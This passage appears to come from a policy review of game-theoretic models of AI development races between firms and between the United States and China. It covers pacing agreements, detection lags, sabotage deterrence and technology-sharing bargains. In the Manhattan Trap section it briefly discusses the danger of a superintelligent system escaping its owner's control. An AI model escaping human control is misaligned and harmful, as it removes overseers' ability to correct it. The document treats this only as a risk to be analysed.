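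The other boundary concerns a firm that is ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. Suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold. By racing, it raises the growth of its profits by (1 − *g*)α but exposes itself to the hazard. By slowing to *g* for a while, it avoids the hazard. Its rival's progress costs it β either way, so β drops out of the comparison. The leader does better to slow down, at least for a while, when

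λ > (1 − *g*)α.

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem combines the two comparisons. Below the first boundary (0.5 in the example), racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing from a level start is not. From the first boundary to the second (1.0 in the example), both are equilibria. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

A hazard that grows with distance has no single value to compare with the boundaries. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

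In this theorem, an equilibrium requires each firm's plan to be its best choice in every position the two firms could be in, including positions they never reach. Above the second boundary, 1.0, this rules out a plan to race in every position, because a firm with that plan would want to abandon it as soon as it was ahead. Only a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other advances the frontier and the danger is just as great. A firm that is level with a rival it believes will never slow down therefore still has no reason to slow down first.

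### Giving up a lead

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader lets a firm that is behind go at full speed until it catches up. The leader has to decide whether a shared safe pace is worth losing its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a lead of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader races, it gets 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit rate. If it slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the rival catches up and then starts pacing, the leader gets about 0.370. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, which makes this a possible fear-of-missing-out race.

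The leader does not need much trust, though. It stands to lose 0.005 and gain 0.025, so it should slow down if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will reciprocate. In the worked example at the beginning, the developers chose simultaneously and needed a probability of two thirds. Here the leader sees what its rival does and can go back to racing immediately, so it loses little by testing the rival's intentions.

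A firm with a bigger lead gives up more by waiting. The table shows the largest lead that a firm on the threshold would give up to reach a shared pace. Pacing together is worth 0.40 in every row.

| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Equilibria | Largest lead the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | racing | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | racing and pacing | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | racing and pacing | 0.29 |
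| 1.1 | 0.323 | pacing | any |

If one unit of time is ten years, a lead of 0.04 is about five months of work at full speed, and a lead of 0.29 is nearly three years. An agreement that is barely inside the coexistence region can therefore hold only between firms that are almost level. A measure that lets one company pull far ahead, such as a large government contract for a single supplier, could make an agreement impossible even if it changed neither the danger nor the market.

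The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they bear the hazard without the growth. At a hazard of 0.9, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than 0.124 units of time, or about 15 months. Two level firms that have raced past the threshold for longer than that do better to keep racing permanently, although both would have preferred to pace if they had begun in time.

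### Trigger strategies

A trigger strategy can also keep firms to an agreement. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either departs from the agreed path. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this sustains permanent pacing exactly when, at every point along the path, pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. The proof covers a wide range of profit functions and assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which makes the threat to race credible.

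The condition is sufficient because a firm that breaks the agreement immediately faces a racing rival and gets no more than it would from a mutual race. It is also necessary because the worst a rival can do in reply is race, which would not deter a firm that prefers a mutual race to pacing.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation usually deters cheating only if the players are patient, because a cheat gains for one round before the other player retaliates. In this model a cheat gets no such round, so the dilemma disappears and the firms can sustain joint pacing whenever both prefer it to joint racing. Below the lower boundary they are in deadlock, meaning both prefer joint racing. Real firms cannot see each other's unreleased systems, so a cheat can build a lead before being detected, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

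The threat is much stronger in some parts of the coexistence region than in others. A firm that breaks the agreement loses about 14 per cent of its payoff at a hazard of 0.9 but only 4 per cent at 0.6. At 0.6, a modest error in estimating the hazard, or a new investor with a different view of it, could end the agreement.

Another problem with threatening to race forever is that if a firm mistakenly concludes that its rival has cheated, both end up in a permanent race. The pacing equilibrium in the main theorem avoids this by letting the firms recover from a breach. The firm that ran ahead waits for the other to catch up, and then both go back to pacing, unless the lead or the distance above the threshold has become too large. An agreement between companies would similarly benefit from specifying in advance how a company that has broken the limit can return to it.

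The agreement that benefits the firms most is not necessarily the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that when *r* + λ is below α, both firms can do better by taking turns, one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The first turn takes the frontier past the safety threshold. In the example, this requires fairly patient firms, with *r* below 1.1 at a hazard of 0.9. Two companies might accurately call this cooperation, but it would expose everyone else to a danger that pacing avoids.

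### Coordination and enforcement

In the coexistence region, an agreement only has to coordinate the firms. Both need to know where the threshold is, when to start pacing and what counts as a departure, and each has to believe that the other understands this too. A published standard and a public commitment might be enough. The agreement doesn't need to be enforced in court, because the prospect of a race already deters firms from breaking it.

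Below the lower boundary, the companies would not want such an agreement. At a hazard of 0.4, each gets 0.417 from a joint race and 0.40 from joint pacing. A regulator could change this by taking a fixed share of the profits of any company above the threshold. At a share of 4 per cent, joint pacing becomes as good as racing, and pacing becomes an equilibrium. The share must exceed 20 per cent to make a leader on the threshold slow down when its rival is sure to race. Between those two levels, the levy makes an agreement possible, but the companies still have to reach one.

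Competition law may prevent firms from making agreements they could otherwise reach by themselves. Two competitors that agree to release better products more slowly look rather like a cartel. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a rule of reason to some joint research ventures and standards bodies, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. Gan's model supports treating standards for research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not show that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

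### Faster safety research

Raising *g* is the only change in this model that makes pacing more attractive without taking anything from either firm. In the example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts the coexistence region, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, from hazards between 0.5 and 1.0 to hazards between 0.4 and 0.8. At a hazard of 0.9, only pacing remains an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.45, where racing was the only equilibrium, pacing becomes one too.

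When safety work speeds up, firms that pace can also go faster, so they give up less growth. The value of pacing rises from 0.40 to 0.417, while the value of racing at a hazard of 0.9 stays at 0.345. The firms also have more time to reach an agreement, because they can race past the threshold for about 27 months, instead of 15, before it is too late to turn back.

Both boundaries are proportional to the gap between the threshold's speed and the firms' maximum speed. If the maximum is *m* instead of 1, they become (*m* − *g*)(α − β) and (*m* − *g*)α. Cutting the maximum from 1 to 0.9, for instance by limiting computing power, therefore has the same effect on them as raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6. Automated AI research, the main worry in *Pacing the Frontier*, would raise the boundaries instead. Even if it doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, the boundaries would double to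 1.0 and 2.0, and a hazard of 0.9 would allow only racing. An agreement would then survive only if the faster race were also more dangerous.

Faster safety research helps less when the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. The equilibria then depend on how steeply the hazard rises. The table gives the range of slopes at which racing and pacing are both equilibria. Below that range only racing is stable, and above it only pacing is.

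| Case | Slopes at which both equilibria exist |
|---|---|
| Original values (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3) | 2.9 to 7.5 |
| Safety almost as fast as full speed (*g* close to 1) | 2 to 4 |
| Less harm from a rival's progress (β = 0.5) | 4.2 to 6.4 |
| More patient firms (*r* = 2) | 1.9 to 5.3 |

At a slope of 3, the racing equilibrium survives at any speed of safety research short of full speed. When *g* is close to 1, racing firms move away from the threshold so slowly that serious danger lies in a future they heavily discount. Faster safety research still makes the race much safer for a while. The chance of a disaster within the first unit of time is 53 per cent with *g* = 0.5 and 1.5 per cent with *g* = 0.99. But because the firms never stop, the chance with *g* = 0.99 reaches 78 per cent after ten units.

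Gan's results are less encouraging. In Gan's main scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to the same speed. But because speed is now less dangerous, each lab raises capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of its computing power, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. This speed-up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain across the improvements that Gan tries. Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms cannot respond like this because they are already at full speed.

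Faster safety research is still beneficial in both models, since even in Gan's the labs keep most of the gain. In both, slowing down is worthwhile only if safety research progresses during the delay. If it produced nothing, a delay in Gan's model would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so there would be no reason for a single lab to slow down or for a common rule to require it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody knows how productive safety research is. A government that funds it to make an agreement possible is therefore relying on productivity it cannot yet measure.

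Fudenberg and Koh also do not address who would pay for safety research. In their model, the threshold advances regardless of what the firms do. A real company that paid for safety research would share the benefit with its rival, which is a standard argument for public funding. A real pause might also slow safety research if that research depends on studying the most advanced systems.

### When weaker rivalry makes restraint harder

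Lowering β can encourage racing, even though each firm then has less to fear from its rival's progress. At a hazard of 0.6 and the original values, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing 0.385, so the firms can sustain an agreement. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, pacing is worth 0.444 and racing 0.476. The lower boundary rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which is above the hazard of 0.6, so only racing is stable.

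The values of racing and pacing both rise because each firm now suffers less from the other's progress. Racing gains more because the rival progresses twice as fast in a race as it does under pacing. The measure has removed half the harm that racers did to each other, and avoiding that harm was part of what made an agreement attractive.

The profit formula shows why this differs from reducing the gain from being ahead. The exponent, α × own capability − β × rival's capability, is the same as

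(α − β) × own capability + β × lead over the rival.

A policy has to lower α and β by the same amount to reduce the reward for a lead without changing what firms earn from advancing together. This lowers the upper boundary and leaves the lower one where it is. In the score contest, weakening the effect of a lead on market share does roughly this when the firms are nearly level, which is why it slowed the firms there. Lowering β alone protects each firm from the other's progress but leaves it with the full return on its own.

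| Measure (*g* = 0.5 unless stated) | Boundaries | At a hazard of 0.6 | At a hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.5 and 1.0 | both | both |
| Faster safety research (*g* = 0.6) | 0.4 and 0.8 | both | only pacing |
| Less harm from the rival's progress (β = 0.5) | 0.75 and 1.0 | only racing | both |
| Less reward for a lead (α = 1.5, β = 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.75 | both | only pacing |
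| Less reward for own progress (α = 1.5, β = 1) | 0.25 and 0.75 | both | only pacing |

A government could guarantee each company a fixed amount of business that a better rival cannot take away. If the companies still earn as much as before from improving their own systems, this guarantee lowers only β and may end an agreement to slow down. A transfer from the leader to the runner-up that grows with the lead also lowers β, but it reduces how much the leader keeps of what it gains by pulling ahead as well.

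The warning applies most clearly when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows with distance, lowering β also makes firms care more about the later, more dangerous part of the race, because their profits there are larger. As the table of slopes shows, halving β then narrows the coexistence region from both sides, so that only racing is stable at a slope of 3.5 and only pacing is stable at a slope of 7. Reducing the harm rivals do to each other is therefore most likely to backfire when the technology is moderately dangerous, and may help when it is very dangerous.

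### Patience

With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the boundaries. When the hazard grows with distance, the danger is greatest late in the race, and firms that discount less give it more weight. Fudenberg and Koh prove that patience then always favours pacing. In the example, lowering *r* from 3 to 2 makes pacing possible at a slope of 2.5, where only racing was stable before, and removes the racing equilibrium at a slope of 6.5.

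A company with secure long-term owners probably behaves more patiently than one that has to raise money every few months. But longer-term finance would give owners more reason to hold back only if they thought the danger would grow as the race went on, rather than stay the same at every stage.

### Unknown risks, other developers and everyone else

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If they disagree about it, the less worried firm decides the outcome. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 prefers to race, and its rival will soon race too, even if that rival puts the hazard at 0.9. Evidence that raises the less worried firm's estimate can therefore do more for an agreement than evidence that raises its rival's.

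Uncertainty favours racing even when the firms agree about the hazard. Suppose both think it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average is 0.6, and a known hazard of 0.6 would support an agreement to slow down. But racing forever is worth 0.5 if the hazard is 0 and about 0.31 if it is 1.2, an average of 0.406, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. The chance that the technology is harmless raises the value of racing more than the chance of greater danger lowers it, because a firm can lose no more than its own profits. Research that established the hazard before the race began would let the firms pace if it was high and go ahead if it was not.

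An agreement also needs a threshold that both firms can measure. No accepted test measures how much capability current safety methods can handle, and each company would have an interest in a high estimate. If two firms set the threshold at different levels, one may believe it is keeping to the agreement while the other sees a breach and starts to race.

A third developer could undo an agreement between two. The danger depends on the most advanced firm, so if one firm races regardless, the others can reduce the danger by slowing down only if they are ahead of that firm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, larger groups also put more of their resources into speed.

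Like the teams in Han's models, the firms here count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted society's losses. At a hazard of 0.4, for example, the two firms together gain 0.033 by racing instead of pacing. If a disaster would cost outsiders more than about three years of one firm's initial profits, the expected damage to them, discounted at the firms' own rate, exceeds that gain. Customers might value faster progress, which would raise this threshold, but a disaster of the kind these models describe would cost far more than three years of a company's profits.

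A government can impose a limit on its own companies even if they don't want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where no authority could impose a limit on both countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) says that an agreement between two states holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

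## Models of two states: moratoria, bargains and threats

Several researchers have modelled the United States and China directly. With no one to enforce it, an agreement between them lasts only while both prefer keeping it to breaking it. In most of these models, greater danger makes restraint more likely, but in one, the prospect of a disaster that ruins both sides doesn't affect either side's decision, however severe the disaster would be.

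### Two speeds and a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organization RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with fewer precautions. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

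With made-up values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, a country expects:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stays at baseline** | 6 | 4.4 − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | 7.6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If the rival stays at the baseline, the country avoids the cost by doing the same. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium when

*c* ≥ (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

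which is 1.6 here. Below that value, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival accelerates, the country pays *c* whatever it does, so it accelerates too. A joint race is therefore an equilibrium at any cost, and greater danger can bring the countries into the coexistence region but never out the other side.

Greater danger still helps inside that region, because it lowers the trust each country needs in its rival. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability of at least 1.6/*c*, which is 80 per cent at a cost of 2 and 20 per cent at a cost of 8.

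Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments need a shared assessment of the risk and a way to verify each other's actions.

The second version of the game runs in rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. A country that breaks an agreement has an advantage for only one round, because its rival accelerates from the next round on. If a country earns the same income at either pace until AGI arrives, the agreement holds when *c* exceeds 1.6 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. At a 10 per cent chance, *c* needs to exceed only 0.16. If accelerating alone raises a country's income before AGI arrives, *c* has to be higher.

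A round here represents the detection lag, the time a country takes to learn that its rival has changed course. The threat of retaliation therefore weakens as AGI gets closer.

### How shared ruin cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Suppose a working system is worth 20 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and the system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses *D*.

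| Cost of disaster (*D*) | State deploys first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 40 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 0 |
| 200 | −34 | −40 | 0 |

A state's expected payoff is always 6 higher if it deploys first than if its rival does, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same either way. Once *D* exceeds 30, a state that deploys expects a net loss, but it still prefers that to coming second. Tan calls this range the suicide region and shows that it widens as the loss from a disaster grows.

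Tan concludes from this that a limited disaster that served as a warning would not stop the racers, and that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they do not change the payoffs.

The last column of the table suggests a different reading. When *D* is 25, a state that is sure its rival will wait still gains by deploying, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *D* is 40 or more, the same state does better to wait. The suicide region is therefore a coexistence region, with a fear-of-missing-out race inside it. A pause that both sides believed in could hold there without any change to the payoffs.

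Greater danger also makes such a pause easier to reach. Suppose that if both states try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. If *D* is 40, a state should then wait if it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to wait, but if *D* is 100, 18 per cent is enough. A warning disaster that raised both governments' estimates of *D* could therefore help them pause, though a government that was sure its rival was about to deploy would still not wait.

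### Whether one side's restraint lowers the danger

Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues to timing. They model the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. But both models imply the same best choice for a state whose rival will race regardless, because the harm from a disaster cancels out in each. Racing is also not inevitable once a race has started. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop mid-race because each knows that the other will follow.

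What decides the disagreement is how much a state reduces the total risk by holding back. Racing is the better choice when

gain from racing > *D* × (risk if the state races − risk if it holds back).

If the rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, the difference in brackets is zero and *D* has no effect. If the rival will also hold back, the difference equals the whole risk, and a large enough *D* makes holding back the better choice.

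Between these cases, whether the state prefers to hold back depends on its rival's precautions. Suppose that in Tan's example the rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 20 per cent for the state's own. Holding back then halves the risk, and the state prefers to let its rival go first if *D* exceeds 60.

If the rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the state lowers the risk by going first, and a larger *D* makes it more eager to race. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified competing on these grounds. They cannot all be right that their own systems are the safest. Credible evidence that a rival takes equal care would remove the motive, while a disaster that served as a warning would strengthen it.

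Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. One requires whoever deploys first to post collateral, which is forfeited if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The collateral has to be 2*D* to make a state wait as long as would be best for both, because each state loses *D* in a disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but suggests that smaller sums would still help. Two rival states would also have to agree on who holds the money.

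The other remedy is to share the prize. At a *D* of 100, the runner-up would need to receive 40 per cent of it. Sharing works even when one side's restraint does not reduce the danger, because it reduces the gain from coming first.

### A pause from in front and from behind

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one state's restraint does reduce the danger. Their preprint asks when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be in a state's own interest. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause, with none. Four variables determine the outcome:

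- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, which is 0 if the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner and 1 if it gets nothing
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which determines how often the slower side wins anyway

The table applies their formulas to two states of equal capability.

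| Case | Cost at which a joint pause becomes stable | Cost at which a joint race stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two costs, both equilibria exist. Greater uncertainty helps because it makes cutting corners less useful. Against an equally capable state that pauses, a racing state wins 82 per cent of the time in the first row and 68 per cent in the second. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so it would be better described as luck in the contest.

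Unlike in the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, states stop racing if a disaster would be harmful enough. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time, and its system is then safe. Its pause therefore lowers the risk of disaster from 15 to 12.3 per cent. If a disaster would be that harmful, the reduction is worth giving up most of its chance of winning.

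This requires an unusual pause, in which the state keeps building with full precautions. A state that stopped building could not win against a racing rival, so stopping alone would leave the risk at 15 per cent. The expected cost of a disaster would then be the same whether it stopped or raced, so a joint race would be stable however costly a disaster was. A joint halt could still be stable, but if each state valued its present position halfway between defeat and victory, the cost of a disaster would have to be at least about 2.3. A true moratorium therefore depends much more on trust than the table suggests.

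A clear lead changes the order in which the states become willing to stop. Suppose the prize is winner-takes-all, uncertainty is low, and the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both race if the cost is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The chance of a disaster is then about 6 per cent, because the frontrunner still wins 62 per cent of the time. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the frontrunner would pause anyway.

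A joint pause therefore requires a higher cost when one state leads (3.6) than when the two are level (1.6), but once the cost is that high, a pause is the only equilibrium. Between level states, a race remains possible up to a cost of 8.9. Diplomats who want a pause between unequal states should probably focus on the laggard, for instance by guaranteeing it something if it comes second.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the harm from a disaster as high. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since. These show growing concern, but they don't show that any government considers a disaster 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The opinion polls they cite cover mainly Americans. Two of the seven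 researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter and now campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development, rather than slowing it, could make relations between the powers more stable.

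### The dangers of winning

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and derive three dangers of racing from them.

The first is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the racing state's project as a threat to its survival. The rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The racing state could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rival believed it could win the race itself. In the last case, the race would be close and victory uncertain.

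The second danger is losing control of the system. A technology that could defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly, or rivals could catch up, and rapid improvement leaves the least time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens, which might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

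Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it expected the other to, and call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back as long as it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.)

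Their numerical example shows how a government could still decide to race. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds superintelligence. It would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent.

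The danger to democracy is the weakest part of the game-theoretic case for restraint. It gives citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but the officials who decide whether to race might be the ones who gain power from it. The danger of war is a better reason, because a state that does not build has no AI project for its rival to attack. Restraint reduces that part of the risk even if the rival races anyway, so some of the danger of war still counts against racing.

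### Breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against such agreements in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that they would be extremely unstable in a tight race because breaking out of them is too easy. A lead of a few months in reaching superintelligence could be decisive, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Tan similarly predicts that good monitoring can calm the early part of a race, but that a laggard that sees its rival close to finishing may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

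The round-by-round game of Abraham and colleagues can test this argument. Suppose a country making a dash is certain to beat a rival that stays at the baseline, so *x* is 0. The advantage of accelerating alone then rises from 1.6 to 4. If the rival can respond only after the dash has succeeded, the threat of retaliation has no effect, and an agreement holds only if *c* exceeds 4. If the rival can respond sooner, a lower *c* is enough. With *c* at 1, the agreement holds as long as the cheating country has less than a one-in-four chance of reaching AGI before its rival reacts.

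Breakout therefore makes an agreement unstable when superintelligence is near, detection is slow and the cheating country thinks its own dash would be fairly safe. An agreement can change the first two conditions. It can keep both countries so far from superintelligence that a dash would take longer than detecting it, just as a country's nuclear programme can be kept well short of a bomb. A limit on speed alone would not do this for long, because both countries would still get closer to superintelligence.

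*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes limits of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The restriction on research is harder to check, but it matters because better methods could shorten a dash even if nobody bought another chip.

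Katzke and Futerman's argument applies especially to the danger that cheating poses to the cheat. The faster a dash must be to succeed, the less likely the cheat is to keep control of the result. This answers Aschenbrenner only if governments believe it. A government that trusted its methods of control would expect a low *c* and a large prize, and its rival would have good reason to be afraid.

Tan recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that the side about to lose has less reason to panic. As with a windfall clause, though, the winner could refuse to share the prize once the race was over.

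### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can compensate the laggard with technology along the way. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) takes this idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plays an important part in providing that help.

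In each period of their model, two states decide whether to do research. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, the leader gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently.

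The leader is then certain to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Money would not work as well as technology. A laggard that received a single large payment could go back to racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and it would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

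When transformative AI is very valuable and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one illustration, the loss per period from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it is likely to win anyway. Export controls that widen a lead could therefore remove the leader's reason to bargain. But if ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any deal.

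The main objection is that the leader may help its rival build what the rival has promised not to build. Stafford and Trager note that critics say the same of civilian nuclear assistance. The problem could be worse for AI, since many methods and chips serve both ordinary products and more dangerous systems. A leader could share finished applications and withhold the methods behind them, but the rival would then find it harder to resume the race, which would weaken the threat that makes the leader keep its side of the bargain.

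The bargain ends the race by having the laggard concede, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. If superintelligence is as decisive as Katzke and Futerman assume, a great power is unlikely to concede in exchange for older technology. The bargain also leaves in place any danger from the leader's own system, although a leader without a competitor has more time for precautions.

### Threats of sabotage

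In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to deter a race with the threat of sabotage. They describe a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, similar to nuclear deterrence, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it preventively.

In the one-shot game of Abraham and colleagues, sabotage can make restraint stable even if it usually fails. With *c* at 1, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating alone and 6 by holding back. Suppose successful sabotage stops the racing country's project and lets the careful rival win, leaving the racing country with 2. A country then prefers to hold back if sabotage has more than a 13 per cent chance of success. Sabotage also stops the rival from completing the dangerous system, so even a state acting alone can reduce the total risk.

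But the ability to sabotage a rival also gives a country a reason to attack even one that is honouring an agreement, unless it fears retaliation. Successful sabotage raises the country's expected payoff from 3.4 to 10 if the rival is racing, and from 6 to 10 if the rival is keeping to the baseline.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds this outcome in a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The incentives become worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

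In the model of Abraham and colleagues, repetition helps because a cheated country can always retaliate in the next round. If an early breakthrough let one side disable the other, the disabled side might be unable to retaliate, and each side would have a reason to strike first.

The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Sabotage would be a response to research, which is harder to interpret than the attacks that nuclear deterrence threatens to answer. The two states may disagree about where ordinary progress ends and a bid for dominance begins. If the line is vague, a state may attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. The threat also encourages states to hide and fortify their data centres, which makes later projects harder to judge.

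In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, Mazarr proposes a combination of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as the alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, which they put ahead of winning the race or slowing it. They want the United States to be able to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities however fast the technology develops.

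States can build resilience without an agreement, and it can make an agreement easier by reducing what the loser of a race stands to lose. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm a disaster must do for a joint pause to be stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. But defences that also made an uncontrolled system less destructive would weaken the fear that supports restraint. If they reduced a disaster's harm from 1.7 to 0.7 at the same time, a pause that had been stable would no longer be, and the states would be more likely to risk a disaster, though a less harmful one.

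## Models of information: verification, transparency and the visibility of rivals' progress

An agreement to slow down lasts only if each side finds out soon enough when the other breaks it. In most models so far, developers see each other's moves either immediately or one round later. When the delay can vary, its length helps determine whether an agreement can hold at all. Information about whether a rival has broken its promise supports agreements, but information about its capabilities can make a race more intense and dangerous, because a developer that learns its rival is close behind may cut its precautions to stay ahead.

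### How long cheating can go unnoticed

In the basic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms pace themselves to a safety threshold and see each other's speed at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag, *L*, which is the time between a firm developing a new capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability stays hidden, earns nothing and poses no danger.

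A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival responds, which puts it (1 − *g*)*L* ahead. From then on both firms go at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster ends the race. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

(1 − exp(−*KL*))/*K* + exp(−*KL*)/(*K* + β(1 − *g*)), where *K* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ.

The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing continues if it is worth at least as much as the sum of the two terms.

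Fudenberg and Koh state the condition without a numerical example. Pacing is worth 0.40 with the values used earlier (*r* = 3, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5) and a hazard of 0.9. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. Pacing and cheating are worth the same at a detection lag of about 0.61, so pacing fails at any longer lag. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

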